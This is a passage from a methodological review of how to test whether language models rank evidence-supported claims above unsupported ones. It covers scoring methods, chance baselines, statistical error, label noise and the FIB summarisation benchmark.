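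Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar problem in linguistics in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They treat a sentence's probability as the product of two things: how likely people are to express its message, and whether it expresses that message grammatically. A model can reasonably assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia. The ranking is wrong as a judgement of grammar, but it doesn't show that the model has failed to learn it.

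In a well-matched pair, both sentences have the same likely message $m$. Under the researchers' assumptions, the grammatical sentence $g$ and the ungrammatical sentence $u$ have log-probabilities of roughly

$$\log P(g) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(u) \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + k,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small probability of making a grammatical error and $k$ is roughly constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves the cost of the error. Without matching, the message stays in the comparison.

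The results fit this account. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B ranked about 80% of the matched pairs correctly. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and used scores to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5), even after corrections for length or word frequency.

Pairs of claims need the same care, but matching can't remove as many of the differences between them. A grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical partner can mean the same thing, whereas a supported claim and an unsupported one must say different things. For example, people may write about bridges opening more often than about bridges being widened, and rewording the claims won't remove that difference. The tester has to measure its effect by scoring the claims without the evidence, or cancel it by crossing claims and evidence.

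### Perplexity as a fact-checker

Lee and colleagues' fact-checker places evidence before a claim and computes perplexity over the claim's tokens only. They chose the perplexity cut-off using 2, 10 or 50 labelled examples. In their illustration, which used no evidence, GPT-2's perplexity was 96.74 for the supported claim "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" and 328.23 for the unsupported claim "All dogs speak English fluently".

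This comparison can't show that falsity raised the perplexity, because the dogs claim is a bizarre sentence on another subject and its oddness could explain the whole gap. Lee and colleagues also list a closer match, "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases", with a perplexity of 201.10. Changing one word roughly doubled the perplexity, which is better evidence that falsity raised it. But a supported claim about Beyoncé's fame had a perplexity of 23.03, so it differed from the supported handwashing claim by a factor of four, even though both were supported.

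Even the hand-washing result has another possible explanation. "Prevents the spread of diseases" is a stock phrase, and GPT-2 might assign it a higher probability than "helps the spread of diseases" after any subject. A tester could check by replacing "Washing hands" with "Sneezing in crowds". If the version with "prevents" still had the lower perplexity, the score would reflect how familiar the phrase is rather than whether the claim is supported.

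The main experiments give a clearer picture because the researchers also removed the evidence. These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-2 model with 50 labelled examples:

| Claims | With evidence | Without evidence | Always choosing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 73.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| COVID-19, scientific | 78.2% | 73.4% | 58.7% |
| COVID-19, social and political | 72.8% | 72.0% | 77.4% |

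On FEVER, most of the improvement over guessing depended on the evidence. On the scientific COVID-19 claims, most of the improvement remained without the evidence, so the score largely reflected familiarity or wording. On the social and political claims, the evidence made almost no difference, and the method was less accurate than always answering "unsupported", although it did better on a measure that weights the two labels equally.

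The test became harder when Lee and colleagues added a negated version of each scientific claim, keeping the evidence the same and reversing the label. The smallest GPT-2 model, using two labelled examples, fell from 66.8% to 53.0% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The perplexities of a claim and its negation differed by 122 on average, but this average ignores which was higher, so it doesn't show how often the supported version had the lower perplexity.

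### Asking the model for a verdict

A tester can also show the model a claim and ask whether it is true. The score is the probability that the model's next token is the answer "True", usually written P(True). Dividing by the combined probability of the two permitted answers gives a normalised version:

$$s(c) = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid c)}{P(\text{True} \mid c) + P(\text{False} \mid c)}.$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to "True" and 0.10 to "False" for one claim, and 0.40 to each for another, with the remaining probability on other replies. The raw score is the probability of "True", and the normalised score divides it by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The second claim therefore has the higher raw score, but the first has the higher normalised score, at 0.75 to 0.50. To test whether the model can judge support instead of recalling facts, the tester includes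 the evidence in the prompt and asks whether it supports the claim.

This score depends less on the claim's length and wording, because the model scores the same short answer each time. But the model must also understand the question and express its answer in the right form. Hu and colleagues object to this kind of test for grammar, since a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could know the structure of a language and still fail. Models can also lean towards answering "True", which affects a ranking only when the leaning varies with the subject or phrasing.

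### The same claim under two prefixes

Srey and colleagues reverse the question. Instead of giving the model a claim and scoring the word "True", they tell it that a true statement follows and score the claim. They then score the same claim after a prefix announcing a false statement. With prefixes $T$ and $F$, the score is the log-ratio

$$r(c) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\log P(c \mid T) - \log P(c \mid F)\right],$$

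which they average over five pairs of prefixes with different wording. One pair is "The following statement is factually true:" and the same sentence with "false".

Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the probability that the claim is true:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{true} \mid c)}{P(\text{false} \mid c)} = \log\frac{P(c \mid \text{true})}{P(c \mid \text{false})} + \log\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}.$$

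The last term is the same for every claim, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The model's likelihoods only approximate the ideal ones in this equation. If its log-likelihoods are off by $e_T$ after the first prefix and $e_F$ after the second, the log-ratio (before dividing by length) is off by $e_T - e_F$, so any error common to both cancels. Suppose a claim has log-likelihoods of −20 and −22, and a rare name in it lowers both by 5. They become −25 and −27, and the difference is still 2.

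Errors that arise with only one prefix do not cancel. For example, a popular myth might score well after the "false" prefix because people often repeat it to debunk it, but an obscure falsehood would not have its score raised in this way.

The test used 48,680 true and false statements on six topics, with matching translations in eight languages. Srey and colleagues scored them with twelve pairs of models of up to 14 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a base model (trained only to predict text) and its instruction-tuned version. The models saw no evidence, so these AUROC values concern facts from memory:

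| Language | Log-likelihood | Perplexity | P(True) | Normalised P(True) | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| French | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Hindi | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Portuguese | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
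| Thai | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Four other measures, based on the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, averaged between 0.55 and 0.57. A related method that also compares the claim's likelihood under true and false descriptions, but reports only a verdict, averaged 0.60. The difference between the claim's likelihoods after the "true" and "false" prefixes gave 0.69, higher than the likelihood after the "true" prefix alone (0.63) or the "false" prefix alone (0.60).

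Every score was weaker in Hindi and Thai, although the statements were translations of the same facts. Missing knowledge may explain only part of the gap. When the researchers trained one model to match its Hindi log-ratios to its English ones, without telling it which statements were true, its AUROC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English.

The tie between normalised P(True) and the log-ratio conceals a large difference. The means combine three settings, and the two scores behave differently in them:

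| Score | Base model, plain text | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Log-ratio | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

All three scores fell after instruction tuning (a form of post-training), and again when the prompt was in chat format. Normalised P(True) was the best score in plain text, but in chat format it was close to guessing. One possible reason is that a chat model tends to start its reply with something other than the expected answer, so the score compares two very small probabilities. A low AUROC in chat format doesn't show that tuning erased the facts, since the same models reached 0.75 in plain text.

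### Scores from entailment models, reward models and judges

An entailment model reads the evidence and the claim and usually divides its probability among three labels: the evidence entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The obvious score is the probability of entailment,

$$s(c, E) = P(\text{entailed} \mid E, c).$$

A tester could also rank claims by how low their probability of contradiction is, which can reverse the ranking by entailment. Suppose one claim gets 0.30 for entailment and 0.05 for contradiction, and another gets 0.35 and 0.60. The second has the higher entailment probability, but the first looks much less likely to be refuted. Entailment classifiers can rely on word overlap or on the claim alone. The FEVER-trained classifier that Schuster and colleagues tested often kept its verdict when the evidence changed.

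A reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x, y)$. In the usual training method, the difference between two rewards determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)]}}.$$

A reward is meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another response to the same prompt. A lead of 3 means a predicted chance of about 95% that raters would prefer the higher-scoring response. Raters also respond to qualities such as tone, so the reward reflects whether a claim is supported only to the extent that they checked. The tester also has to supply a prompt that the claim could answer, and the wording of that prompt can change the reward.

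In a prompted choice, an AI judge sees both claims and names the better supported one. The answer can depend on which claim comes first, so the tester should ask in both orders. If the model's probabilities are available, the score for a claim is the average probability of choosing it:

$$s(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{choose } c \mid c \text{ first}) + P(\text{choose } c \mid c \text{ second})\right].$$

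Unlike the other scores, this one belongs to the claim only in comparison with its partner.

### What closed models allow

Log-likelihood, PMI and the log-ratio all require the model's probabilities for a sentence that the tester has written. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with published weights, and in 2021 Holtzman and colleagues could also get them for GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. Commercial interfaces have generally become more restrictive since then and usually don't score a sentence supplied by the user. They return the text that the model generates, and some also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position in that text.

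If a provider returns token probabilities, a tester can compute P(True) or score a choice between "A" and "B". If "False" is missing from the returned list, the tester knows only that its probability was no higher than the lowest one listed. If the provider returns only text, the tester can ask the model for a choice or a rating, or estimate P(True) from repeated answers. With 20 answers and a true probability near 0.5, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so small differences between claims would be hard to detect.

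## What do chance-level and above-chance accuracies show?

### The arithmetic of guessing

Scores unrelated to the evidence still rank the supported claim higher in about half of all pairs, because one of the two claims usually scores higher. With one supported claim and three unsupported ones, guessing is right 25% of the time. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than chance with two options, but twice the chance level with four.

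Both-correct accuracy counts a pair only if the model, judging each claim separately, accepts the supported one and rejects the other. If a model ignores the evidence and answers "supported" at random with probability $q$, it gets both judgements right with probability $q(1-q)$. This is 25% when $q$ is 0.5, 9% when $q$ is 0.9, and zero when the model always gives the same answer, although that model still gets half of the single judgements right.

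This explains some very low results in Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), *One Thousand and One Pairs*. Readers of 67 novels, most of them recent, wrote 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about the plots, and each model judged one claim at a time with the whole book in its prompt. GPT-4o, the best model, got both claims right in 55.8% of pairs. Every model with published weights fell below 25%, and the weakest reached 3.9%. A model that ignored the book and gave the same answer about 96% of the time would score about the same, so the 3.9% doesn't show that the weakest model understood the books and reversed the answers.

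When a system labels claims one at a time, interpreting its accuracy also depends on the mix of labels, as it did for Lee and colleagues' COVID-19 claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 100 real-world claims, 66 of them refuted, so a system that always answered "refuted" would score 66%. The paper's fact-checker scored 65.0%, although it did much better than the constant answer when all four labels counted equally. Ranking tests avoid this problem because every pair contains one supported and one unsupported claim.

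Ties lower the chance level if the tester counts them as errors. Log-likelihoods seldom tie, but ratings often do. A judge that rates claims at random from 1 to 5 gives both claims the same rating in 20% of pairs and ranks 40% of pairs correctly. With a share $t$ of ties, the chance level is $(1-t)/2$. Giving half a point for each tie returns the chance level to 50% and matches the usual definition of AUROC. But a judge that rates every claim 3 then also gets 50%, so the tester should report the share of ties under either rule.

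### How far luck can move a result

A model that guesses will rarely score exactly 50%. For $n$ independent pairs and an expected accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. Falke and colleagues' test of summary sentences has 373 pairs. Chance then has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so a guessing model will usually land between 45% and 55%. A result of 54% is compatible with guessing and one of 58% is hard to explain that way. If a tester tries 20 guessing models, though, about one of them should fall outside the band.

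The formula assumes that each pair is a separate piece of information. Pairs made from the same document usually aren't, because a model that misreads the document may get several of them wrong together. If each document supplies $m$ pairs and the results within a document have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If 3,124 pairs come from 500 documents, or about 6.25 pairs per document, and the correlation is 0.3, the denominator is about 2.57, which leaves about 1,210 effective pairs. The 95% band around chance then widens from 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points on either side.

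A correlation of 0.3 within clusters is plausible, but the tester should measure it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared the usual standard errors with ones that allow for such clusters. The corrected standard error was 1.34 instead of 0.44 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.62 instead of 0.86 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, and 0.51 instead of 0.46 on the reading test RACE-H. If the clusters within each test were equal in size, these ratios would imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

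The simplest remedy is to resample whole documents. The tester draws 500 documents at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy over all their pairs. After repeating this several thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the accuracies as the interval. Pavlíček and colleagues resampled families of related claims in this way, and their 100 FEVER claims belonged to only 43 families. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because several paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites an estimate by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

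To compare two models, the tester should run both on the same pairs and look at where they disagree. Here is an invented result for 373 pairs:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 230 | 50 |
| Model A wrong | 28 | 65 |

Model A scores 75.1% and model B 69.2%. If these scores came from two unrelated samples, the 5.9-point difference would have a margin of error of 6.4 points and could be due to chance. But both models ranked the same pairs, so we can use McNemar's test, which counts only the 78 pairs on which they disagree. Model A is right on 50 of these and model B on 28. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that model A is better. However, the test assumes that the pairs are independent, so when several pairs come from each document, it is better to resample documents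 and recompute the difference each time.

Small tests can still miss real differences. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that if two systems disagree on only ten claims, one has to win nine for the result to differ significantly from chance at the usual 5% level. With twenty disagreements, it has to win fifteen. Their finding that more elaborate searching brought no gain therefore rules out only fairly large gains.

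A judge that writes its answers adds another source of noise, because it may answer the same question differently next time. Pavlíček and colleagues ran one condition twice with identical requests and settings meant to remove randomness, and 20 of 293 verdicts changed. Averaging repeated answers reduces this noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions, where two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the tester ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't replace more documents, because it makes the result more precise only for the questions already in the test.

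### Results of 50% and below

A model can score 50% on thousands of pairs even when its scores respond strongly to something that helps on some pairs and hurts on others. Suppose there are 200 pairs, half with a refuted claim and half with a claim that the evidence doesn't mention. A score that rewards shared words might rank 80 of the 100 "not mentioned" pairs correctly, because the invented details use new words. If the refuted claims reuse the evidence's words while the supported ones paraphrase it, the same score might rank only 20 of those 100 pairs correctly. The total is exactly 50%, and only a breakdown by type of pair would show that the score was far from random. In a crossed design, any fixed preference for one claim cancels out in the same way.

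A third possibility is that the model processes the difference between the claims but the chosen score doesn't register it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with 748 pairs of true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." He asked six base models whether each statement was true, and he also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in all six models, but Gemma 3 4B's answers had an AUROC of only about 0.52. (Laubrock reports sensitivities, from which this and the following AUROCs are calculated.) That model put less than a third of its probability on the two permitted answers, which makes the figure less reliable, but the gap between its answers and the probe's is very large. Because a probe learns from labelled examples,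 its success shows that the information is available inside the model, but not whether the model uses it. A score of 50% therefore can't prove that the information is missing.

If accuracy is far below 50%, the scores must correlate with something that is more common in the unsupported claims. With 373 pairs, guessing is as unlikely to produce an accuracy of 30% as one of 70%.

Laubrock's negated statements show how this happens. The base version of Apertus, a Swiss model, had an AUROC of about 0.27 on them, and about 0.07 when the statement came before the question. Bokaro is in India, so "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true but pairs the city with the wrong country, while "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false but pairs it with the right one. A model that ignored "not" and responded only to whether the city and country match would prefer the false statement nearly every time.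 Laubrock found some support for this explanation. When he trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones, it sorted them the wrong way round. He didn't check whether the model's answers agreed with the probe's on individual statements.

Reversing Apertus's scores wouldn't produce a usable measure of truth. It would turn 0.07 into 0.93, but the model sorted the statements without negation almost perfectly, and the reversed scores would get nearly all of those wrong. Tam and colleagues' benchmark has a similar result, an accuracy of 9.6% when the unsupported summaries were sentences copied from the article.

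### What can 72% mean?

Tam and colleagues also report an accuracy of 72.4%, which is well above chance and well short of perfect. One way to interpret such a figure is to assume that the model "knows" the answer to some pairs and guesses the rest. If it knows a share $k$, it gets all of those right and half of the others, so

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.5}{0.5}.$$

For an accuracy of 0.724, this gives 0.224/0.5, or about 45% known. The remaining 55% are guesses, half of them lucky.

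But nothing about a score requires this split. The score may lean slightly towards support on every pair, with a lot of other variation on top. Call the supported claim's lead over its partner the gap. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the accuracy is the share of the distribution above zero:

$$a = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 72.4% means that the average gap is about 0.6 standard deviations. On this account there is no group of known pairs. Support pushes all the scores in the right direction, and on 27.6% of pairs something else pushes harder.

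The scores might depend entirely on a cue other than support, such as shared words, that happens to favour the supported claim in 72.4% of pairs.

A tester can learn more by rewording every pair and rerunning the test. The table shows the result expected under each account if the rewording preserves the meaning and any cue.

| Account | Right both times | Right once | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
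| The model knows 45% of pairs and guesses afresh on the rest | 58.6% | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| The scores follow a fixed cue | 72.4% | 0% | 27.6% |
| Every pair has the same 72.4% chance each time | 52.4% | 40.0% | 7.6% |

The normal model can produce the last row if all the variation comes from the wording, or the middle row if it all comes from lasting features of the pair. If the variation comes from both, the result can resemble the first row, so two versions of each pair may not be enough to distinguish the normal model from the knows-or-guesses account. With ten rewordings of each pair, the knows-or-guesses account predicts that the language model will get every version right for some pairs and about half the versions right for the rest. A continuous spread of accuracies between those two levels would be evidence against that account.

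The fixed cue needs a different check. If the tester can guess the cue, they can write new pairs in which it favors the unsupported claim. A model that relies on the cue should score well below 50% on these pairs.

### Why matched pairs give higher figures

The same scores can produce quite different accuracies depending on which claims the tester compares. Suppose supported claims score half a standard deviation higher than unsupported ones on average, and both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. If $d$ is the difference in means, in standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, then

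$$a = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right).$$

For a random supported claim and a random unsupported one, the correlation $r$ between their scores is zero and the accuracy is $\Phi(0.354)$, or 64%. Two matched claims about the same bridge share its rare name and much of their wording, which raise or lower both scores together. If this overlap raises $r$ to 0.8, the accuracy is $\Phi(0.791)$, or 79%.

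| What the tester does with the same scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels single claims with the best possible cut-off | 60% |
| Ranks unrelated claims | 64% |
| Ranks matched claims | 79% |

The evidence has the same average effect on the scores in all three rows. Matching removes variation unrelated to support, which is a good reason to do it, but it makes the result a poor guide to how well the score would work on unmatched claims. With a correlation of 0.8, a paired accuracy of 72.4% corresponds to only about 60% for unrelated claims. An accuracy of 79% on matched pairs therefore doesn't show that a model uses evidence better than one with an AUROC of 0.64 on a mixed collection.

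The normal model also helps compare tests with different numbers of options. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had the base version of Llama 3 8B choose among four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. It was right 80.4% of the time, which he converts into a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.91, the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of right and wrong answers. The same accuracy with two options would require a sensitivity of only about 1.21, because the right answer would have to outscore only one wrong answer.

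Real scores fit these assumptions only roughly. When Cacioli measured the probabilities that three models gave to their own answers, the spread for right answers differed from the spread for wrong answers in all 42 conditions. Unequal spreads change the formula with $r$ but not $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, which requires only that the gaps be normally distributed.

### The ceiling set by wrong labels

A perfect model can't score 100% if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose the tester has swapped the labels in a share $e$ of the pairs, and the model's true accuracy is $a$. The model gets credit when it is right about a correctly labelled pair or wrong about a swapped one, so

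$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

A perfect model scores $1-e$ and a guessing model still scores 50%, so wrong labels pull every result towards chance.

Errors usually affect one claim at a time, and then the pair contains two supported claims or two unsupported ones. The formula survives this surprisingly well. If each label has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, and the model in effect tosses a coin when neither claim is better supported, the observed accuracy is

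$$a(1-e)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2e(1-e) + (1-a)e^2,$$

which simplifies to exactly the same expression.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give an idea of how large $e$ can be. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, each with a document and a statement that the document did or didn't support. Four language models checked the examples, and the researchers kept those where at least one model disagreed with the label and gave reasoning that three AI judges found sound. Five of the researchers then reviewed these 344 examples by hand. They judged 117 (6.7% of the collection) to be mislabeled and another 159 (9.1%) to be ambiguous.

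If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 93.3%, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 76.0%. Ambiguous examples lower the achievable score further. A model that labelled every clear example correctly and matched the official label on half of the ambiguous ones would score about 89% on this collection. People also score below 100%, including on the 373 pairs from Falke and colleagues.

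These error rates may be underestimates, since an example reached the human checkers only if a model had disputed its label. The annotators also initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples they inspected, and it took a second round to separate careless mistakes from real ambiguity. But the researchers had deliberately chosen varied and sometimes difficult datasets, so simple claims about a single sentence should have fewer errors. When Karpinska and colleagues had a second reader of the same novel check 152 of their claims, the readers agreed on 148 labels.

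Wrong labels can also change which model looks best. Before the corrections, a small specialised fact-checker called MiniCheck ranked second of nine systems, ahead of OpenAI's o1. After Seo and colleagues fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, o1 ranked second and MiniCheck fifth. Language models determined which labels people checked, so the audit could still have favoured other language models, even though people made the final corrections and the researchers left out the four models that had helped to find the errors.

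### The floor set by the claims alone

A claim's wording can reveal whether it is supported, so it is often more useful to compare a model with a claim-only baseline, which never sees the evidence, than with random guessing.

FEVER is the classic example of a dataset on which a model can beat chance without seeing the evidence. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT, a language model often used for classification, chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time when trained on FEVER's claims alone. Always giving the same answer would have scored 33.3%. The main reason appears to be how annotators wrote the false claims. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of those of "yet to" were in claims labelled "refuted", and the pattern was at least as strong in the development set.

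Real knowledge might also explain some of the 61.7%, since BERT had learnt from Wikipedia. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice. Its accuracy was 57.3% with word representations learnt from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. The learnt representations added only about three points, although BERT's own knowledge could have contributed more.

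The researchers then wrote new claims and evidence to form a crossed design, in which any system that sees only the claim is limited to 50%. On these new examples, a BERT classifier that could see the evidence scored 58.3%, compared with 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims. Much of its higher score on FEVER probably came from recognizing phrases rather than reading the evidence. But the new examples may also have been harder or less natural for other reasons, so give-away words may not explain the whole drop.

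The floor is even higher when FEVER's third label is left out, as it is when every pair has a supported and a refuted claim. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 79.1% accuracy in that setting for a claim-only classifier and 92.2% for one that also saw the evidence. The second classifier closed 84% of the gap between 50% and 100%, but only (92.2 − 79.1)/(100 − 79.1), or about 63%, of the gap between the claim-only floor and 100%. These accuracies are for labelling single claims. If the scores follow the normal model above, the claim-only classifier would correctly rank about 87% of randomly matched pairs of supported and refuted claims.

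A trained classifier shows how well cues in a test's wording predict the correct answers, but a language model that has never trained on FEVER may not use all of those cues. The relevant baseline for that model is its own ranking accuracy without the evidence. Both accuracies are worth reporting. If the trained classifier scores 80% and the model scores 52% without evidence, the wording does predict the answers, but it probably doesn't explain the model's success with the evidence. Tests that supply no evidence can have the same problem. In TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the wording of the answers also helps predict which are true.

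### Leaning towards "false"

Some models label nearly every claim false but can still rank claims correctly. Suppose a model's log-odds for "true" are −1 for the supported claim and −3 for the unsupported one. Both are below zero, so the model labels both claims false and its both-correct accuracy on the pair is zero, even though it ranks the supported claim higher. Adding the same amount to both log-odds could change the labels without changing the order.

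Signal detection theory, a set of methods from research on perception, treats these as separate quantities. Sensitivity is how well the scores separate the two kinds of claim, and the criterion is the cut-off above which the model answers "true". Laubrock found that the base version of OLMo 2 labelled almost every negated statement false, so its labelling accuracy must have been close to 50%, but its log-odds sorted the statements with an AUROC of about 0.71. The base version of Apertus had a similar bias, but this can't explain why its AUROC was below 0.5, because shifting every statement's score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

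In practice, the separation between sensitivity and the criterion isn't perfect. In another experiment, Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, after telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. In 14 comparisons, the models' answers still varied enough to measure both quantities. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, and sensitivity changed reliably in 3. So instructions that encourage one answer mostly move the criterion, but they can also change sensitivity, which is why a tester comparing two models should give both the same prompt.

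Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, reports a possible example of the same lean in a diffusion model, which fills in the words of an answer in any order instead of writing from left to right. He had the model, LLaDA-8B, write justifications for wrong verdicts on real-world claims, masked words such as "true" and "refuted" in them, and then had it choose a verdict given the misleading justification. It labelled 73.4% of the refuted claims correctly but only 17.2% of the supported ones. Its overall accuracy of 57.3% doesn't show this difference, because most of the claims were refuted. With equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, its accuracy would have been 45.3%.

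Devasier suggests that when the justification gives little guidance, the model falls back on an expectation that claims under fact-checking are false. His other explanation is that words such as "hoax" survived the masking in arguments against a claim, while arguments in favour lost most of the words that signalled their position. This second explanation doesn't require a general bias toward "false". Because the experiment recorded only labels, we can't tell whether the model would have ranked the supported claims higher. A tester could find out by comparing the model's probability of "true" for the two claims in each pair under the same kind of misleading justification.

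That comparison requires graded scores. If a model returns only "true" or "false", a strong lean toward one answer gives both claims the same label, so they tie. The lean may also vary with the claim. If the model is more likely to answer "false" when a claim contains a number, for instance, its ranking errors should concentrate in pairs where only the supported claim contains one.

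## With the evidence in view, do models score the supported claim higher?

On the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB; Tam et al., 2022), language models given the evidence usually scored the supported claim higher. How often they did so depended heavily on where the unsupported claim came from. The models all date from 2022 or earlier, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but FIB's control experiments still help interpret such accuracies.

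### How FIB makes its pairs

Each item in FIB has a news article as its evidence and two summaries as its claims. The articles come from XSum, which has BBC stories with very short summaries, and CNN/DM, which has CNN and Daily Mail stories with summaries of several sentences.

The supported summaries started as the reference summaries for 500 XSum articles and 100 CNN/DM articles. Two of the researchers judged each summary, agreed 91.3% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. They rejected a summary if it contained anything the article did not imply. Most XSum references failed this check, usually because they added true information from elsewhere, and the researchers edited them until they passed. About 90% of the supported summaries for XSum are edited references, compared with about 30% for CNN/DM.

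The researchers tried to keep the edits small, but some removed a lot. One reference summary described a five-year-old girl found with her dead father in a crashed car that had been in a ditch for some time. The edited version, "A girl has been found in a crashed car," is supported but much shorter and vaguer, so some of FIB's pairs differ in more than support.

To produce the unsupported XSum summaries, seven models trained on that collection each summarised all 500 articles. The researchers judged 3,124 of the 3,500 summaries unsupported, which reflects the strictness of the standard as well as the quality of the models. For CNN/DM, 15 systems made summaries by extracting passages from the articles, and an earlier study had labelled the results. This produced 457 unsupported summaries of 96 articles. Each unsupported summary is paired with the supported one for the same article.

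The main score is length-normalised PMI, the average increase in the log-probability of a summary's tokens when the model sees the article. Tam and colleagues used it to test 23 models from six families, with 1 billion to 176 billion parameters. They ran three prompts per model and reported the median accuracy.

### Accuracy on XSum

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 69.7% (1.3 billion parameters) | 75.1% (175 billion) |
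| BLOOM | 68.8% (1.1 billion) | 72.4% (176 billion) |
| GPT-2, GPT-Neo and relatives | 72.1% (1.3 billion) | 73.4% (20 billion) |
| T5-LM-Adapt | 68.7% (3 billion) | 69.8% (11 billion) |
| FLAN-T5 | 59.9% (3 billion) | 63.7% (11 billion) |
| T0 | 57.6% (3 billion) | 46.6% (11 billion) |

Larger models did slightly better. Across seven sizes of OPT, accuracy never fell from one model to the next larger one, so the trend is probably real, but the largest model was 135 times the size of the smallest and scored only 5.4 percentage points higher. The most accurate of the 23 models was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and scored 75.4%.

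T0 and FLAN-T5 did worst. Both were trained on XSum along with many other tasks, and Tam and colleagues suggest that XSum's many unsupported reference summaries may be the cause. Their comparison of each unsupported reference with its edited version fits this explanation. Every model not trained on XSum scored the edited version higher at least 81% of the time, compared with 58% and 59% for the two FLAN-T5 models and only 29.6% for the larger T0 model. That T0 model seems to have learnt to favour the kind of summary it saw in training, including the unsupported details.

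### Separating support from style

BLOOM's accuracy of 72.4% could partly reflect a preference for human writing, since people wrote the supported summaries in FIB and models wrote the unsupported ones. To test this, the researchers also paired the human summaries with the 376 model-written summaries that had passed their check, so that both claims in each pair were supported. BLOOM preferred the human summary in 46.2% of these pairs, so on average it had no preference for human writing that could explain the 72.4%.

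But the results behind this average differ widely between the seven summarisers. The table shows how often BLOOM scored the human summary higher than the other one, broken down by which model wrote the other summary and whether it was supported.

| Writer of the other summary | Other summary supported | Other summary unsupported | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 25.8% | 59.6% | 33.8 |
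| distil-PEGASUS | 27.0% | 62.9% | 35.9 |
| BART-large | 41.9% | 65.0% | 23.1 |
| distil-BART | 51.1% | 65.1% | 14.0 |
| BART-base | 56.8% | 72.1% | 15.3 |
| T5-large | 70.6% | 85.1% | 14.5 |
| BLOOM-560m | 71.4% | 92.7% | 21.3 |

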